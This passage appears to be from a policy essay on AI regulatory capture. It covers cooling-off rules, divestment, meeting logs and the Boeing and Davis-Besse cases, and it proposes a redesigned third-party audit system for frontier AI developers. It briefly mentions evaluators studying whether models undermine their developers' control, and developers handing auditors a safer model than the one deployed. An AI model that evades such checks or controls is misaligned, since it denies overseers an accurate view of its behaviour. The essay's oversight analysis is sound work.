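An AI agency with fees like these could hire quickly, but the companies would probably want deadlines in return. Deadlines are a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because a drug company has to finish its trials before it applies, while much of an AI model's testing would have to happen during the review. A levy would be safer, provided the legislature sets the amount without negotiating performance goals with the companies. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding, both for government and for the universities and nonprofits that advise officials, since they may depend on AI companies too.

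### Future jobs, shares and donations

Cooling-off periods often restrict only part of what former officials can do. For a year after leaving, a senior federal official generally can't contact their former agency on a new employer's behalf, but they can take the job immediately and tell their new colleagues whom to call and what to say. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule. For a year after leaving, they can't work at all for a bank they recently supervised.

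The stricter rule suits staff who test AI models, since the evidence on patent examiners suggests that officials do favors for particular future employers. But there are so few frontier developers that a specialist who has tested models from all of them would have to spend a year outside the field, and many would refuse the government job for that reason. The government could pay them for that year, or bar them only from the companies whose models they tested most recently.

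California lawmakers dropped a rule like this for private auditors. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. Under the enacted text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are taking part, but they may do so as soon as their part ends. The law still bars people from auditing a company's work if they had a major role in that work at the company within the previous 12 months.

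Divestment is a simple rule that requires officials to sell their shares in AI companies. It removes a direct reason to favor a company, and federal officials who have to sell can often defer the tax on their gains. But shares in a private developer can be hard to sell, and giving them up could cost someone millions of dollars if the company later goes public. Agencies often grant waivers to avoid losing such people, which weakens the rule for the officials with the most money at stake. The rule should treat shares in Anthropic and OpenAI alike, whatever either company says about regulation.

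Limits on donations work less well, because the Supreme Court lets legislatures cap gifts to candidates but not spending by independent groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission partly solved this problem for investment advisers. An adviser who gives more than a small sum to an official with influence over a government's investments can't earn fees from that government for two years. A similar rule could require attorneys general to give another lawyer any case against a recent donor. It would have to cover gifts to the attorneys general's national committees, where AI companies have sent their money. It would also have to let the official return the gift and keep the case, or a developer could get a tough attorney general taken off a case by donating to the campaign.

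### Meeting logs and public-interest groups

Members of the European Commission publish their meetings with lobbyists, which let researchers calculate the share held with industry. The US Federal Communications Commission goes further, usually requiring anyone who privately lobbies its staff about a pending rule to file a summary of their arguments within two business days.

Such logs are cheap to keep, and they let opponents answer a claim before officials act on it. But they don't record dinners, private messages or conversations with people the rule doesn't cover. A log of who proposed which wording would be more useful than a list of names and dates. If California had required one in 2025, the public might know who asked for the late changes to SB 53.

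Publishing information helps only if someone has the time and standing to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, wanted to give public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. They argued that cooperation between a regulator and a company often serves the public better than constant litigation, but that the same close relationship makes capture easier. They therefore proposed giving a public-interest group three rights:

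- It would see all the information the regulator sees.
- It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It could sue or prosecute the company on the same terms as the regulator.

A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator to get an improper deal. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to win over the group, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role. The proposal is mainly an argument from game theory, not a tested reform. It could slow decisions, and a zealous group might block a settlement that would make people safer.

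In AI, some of the shared information could help people build weapons, so only vetted members of a group could see it. Legislators would also have to decide which public interest needs to be represented, since a group concerned with children may care little about catastrophic risk. An AI safety group that takes money from Anthropic's executives or investors would fail the test of independence, and so would a free-market group that takes money from OpenAI.

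California's SB 813 gives outsiders a much weaker role. Under the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies would only advise on standards and procedures.

### Technical staff and Boeing's self-checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its checking. For the 737 MAX, Boeing picked and paid these employees. Investigators found that before the FAA approved the plane in 2017, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

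During development, Boeing had also greatly increased the power of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. Key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Two crashes that involved MCAS killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Delegation isn't always reckless. The FAA had relied on it for decades, and no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline between February 2009 and April 2018. Boeing's engineers also knew more about the plane than any official could. But the FAA needed enough expertise of its own to notice when something it had delegated had become dangerous. A 2020 law gave the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees do delegated work and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

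AI agencies face the same problem with even fewer experts. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000, though Congress has let financial regulators pay more. Hiring 40 specialists at $400,000 each would cost an AI institute $16 million a year, more than Congress gave the whole American institute in 2024. Developers could still outbid it. Higher pay would mostly help the institute keep people who already prefer public service but can't afford to ignore the pay gap.

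### Rotating inspectors at nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They see the plant every day and can walk in on a repair without notice. The commission normally moves them after seven years at most, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

Other industries provide some evidence for such limits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands, and found that audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before. Familiarity may have made the auditors lenient, although some factories may have fixed the problems found on the earlier visit.

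Rotation did not prevent the NRC's most embarrassing failure of recent decades. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC had wanted the owner to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency's managers, who don't rotate between plants, agreed to wait until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

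Moving inspectors also wastes knowledge. If an inspector needs a year to learn a site, learning takes up 14% of a seven-year posting but a third of a three-year one. Shorter postings would waste less at AI developers, because knowledge of their systems goes out of date quickly. But an inspector who moves between a handful of competing developers will carry their secrets from one to the next, and the companies will cite that as a reason to limit access.

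### Who hires the AI auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It requires large frontier developers in Illinois to have an audit every year from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

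In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer, and that the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can replace a strict auditor the next year, as Gujarat's industrial plants could. Developers have to keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see it, according to DLA Piper (2026). The attorney general could presumably subpoena the report, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

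California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed both. SB 813 requires the state to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The organizations report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to hand over their findings. The state will be able to suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, among other reasons.

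A developer sued for harm can use an SB 813 audit in its defense as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. This may encourage careful companies to get an audit, but it also gives every company a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 covers audits of whether an AI system's internal controls meet state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may do these audits, and the state can remove those who break the rules from the register. Auditors must describe any gaps in their access. This would help outsiders judge the result, but the law requires auditors to give the report only to the company. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. The state estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). California will register these auditors,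 but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire one because lawmakers deleted its audit requirement.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Each company that signed it agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. A board committee can fix problems quickly if it wants to, but its members owe duties to the company, and no official is entitled to the auditor's report.

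The table compares these arrangements with the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring another next year | Developer; no state right to the full report |
| California SB 813 | Developer, from organizations the state designates | Developer may pay | Developer; the state can also end a designation | Developer; no duty to give them to the state |
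| California AB 1405 | Developer, from registered auditors | Usually the developer | Developer; the state can also end a registration | Developer |
| White House accord | Developer | No rule, so probably the developer | Developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nonprofits' own funds, under Anthropic's plan | Anthropic, by ending access | The public, with limited redactions |
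| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reporting rules unsettled in October 2026 |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; fees unclear | OpenAI, by ending access | OpenAI, and the public in part |

In every row, the developer picks the person who checks it. California can limit the choice, but no public official makes it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

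In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove some details, such as customer data and parts of a model's design. METR can also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't ask its examiners to leave, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

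Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture may meet that standard and still have a lot of other business with Anthropic to lose. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid this conflict, but their donors may include people who want stricter rules, so the nonprofits should disclose who funds them.

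OpenAI's chief executive promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a lot:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
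- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, a narrower job than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of the promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose parent organization is suing OpenAI.

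If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo in an interview that the company skipped a test, one of Apollo's conditions bars it from publishing this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. In return, Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look.

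Officials without their own testers will probably rely on these evaluators' reports. An outsider who had never worked in the building would be freer to criticize, but might not know which records to request. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they acknowledged was worse than people's. Six people who share Anthropic's offices for months will learn far more, but may also come to think like its staff. They could keep their access with less risk of this if their findings were published, each person's stay were limited, and a second team worked from the same records without sharing the office.

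### Taking an audit out of the company's hands

Suppose a state requires six developers to have an annual audit, and each pays $2 million to an auditor it chose. A redesign based on the Gujarat trial would move several decisions to a public audit office:

1. The office lists qualified auditors and excludes any that have done other business with the developer in the past two years. It then assigns one by public lottery for up to three years.
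2. Developers pay a levy in proportion to their revenue. The office pays each auditor a fixed price from that fund, whatever the auditor finds, and only the office can dismiss an auditor.
3. A second team repeats a random 20% of the tests without warning, and accurate auditors earn a bonus.
4. The office and the developer receive the full report on the same day, and the office publishes a version without dangerous details.

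All the costs in this table are illustrative. The figure for the office is the midpoint of California's estimate for running its auditor registry.

| Yearly cost | Company-paid audit | Redesigned audit |
|---|---|---|
| Six audits | $12.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Repeat checks | None | $2.4 million |
| Accuracy bonuses | None | $1.2 million |
| Audit office | None | $7.5 million |
| Total | $12.0 million | $26.1 million |

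The redesign costs more than twice as much. But if the six developers together earn $150 billion a year, the levy is less than 0.02% of their revenue. A developer with revenue of $60 billion would pay about $10.4 million, and one with $500 million would pay $87,000 instead of the $2 million it would have spent on its own auditor.

If an auditor invented one result, the second team would have a 20% chance of repeating that test. The chance of repeating at least one of the faked tests would be 67% if the auditor invented five results and 89% if the auditor invented ten. Repeating 40% of all tests would raise the chance for five invented results to 92% and cost another $2.4 million a year.

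On questions of judgment, such as whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the office should drop the bonus, ask two teams for separate answers and publish any disagreement. Because the developer would still control its own computers, it could give auditors a safer version of a model than the one it uses. Auditors would need to record a digital fingerprint of the version they tested and check that it matches the fingerprint of the version in use.

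Developers that could no longer choose their auditor would also lobby over which firms the audit office lists and who runs it. If they persuaded the office to list only lenient firms, the lottery would assign every developer a lenient auditor.
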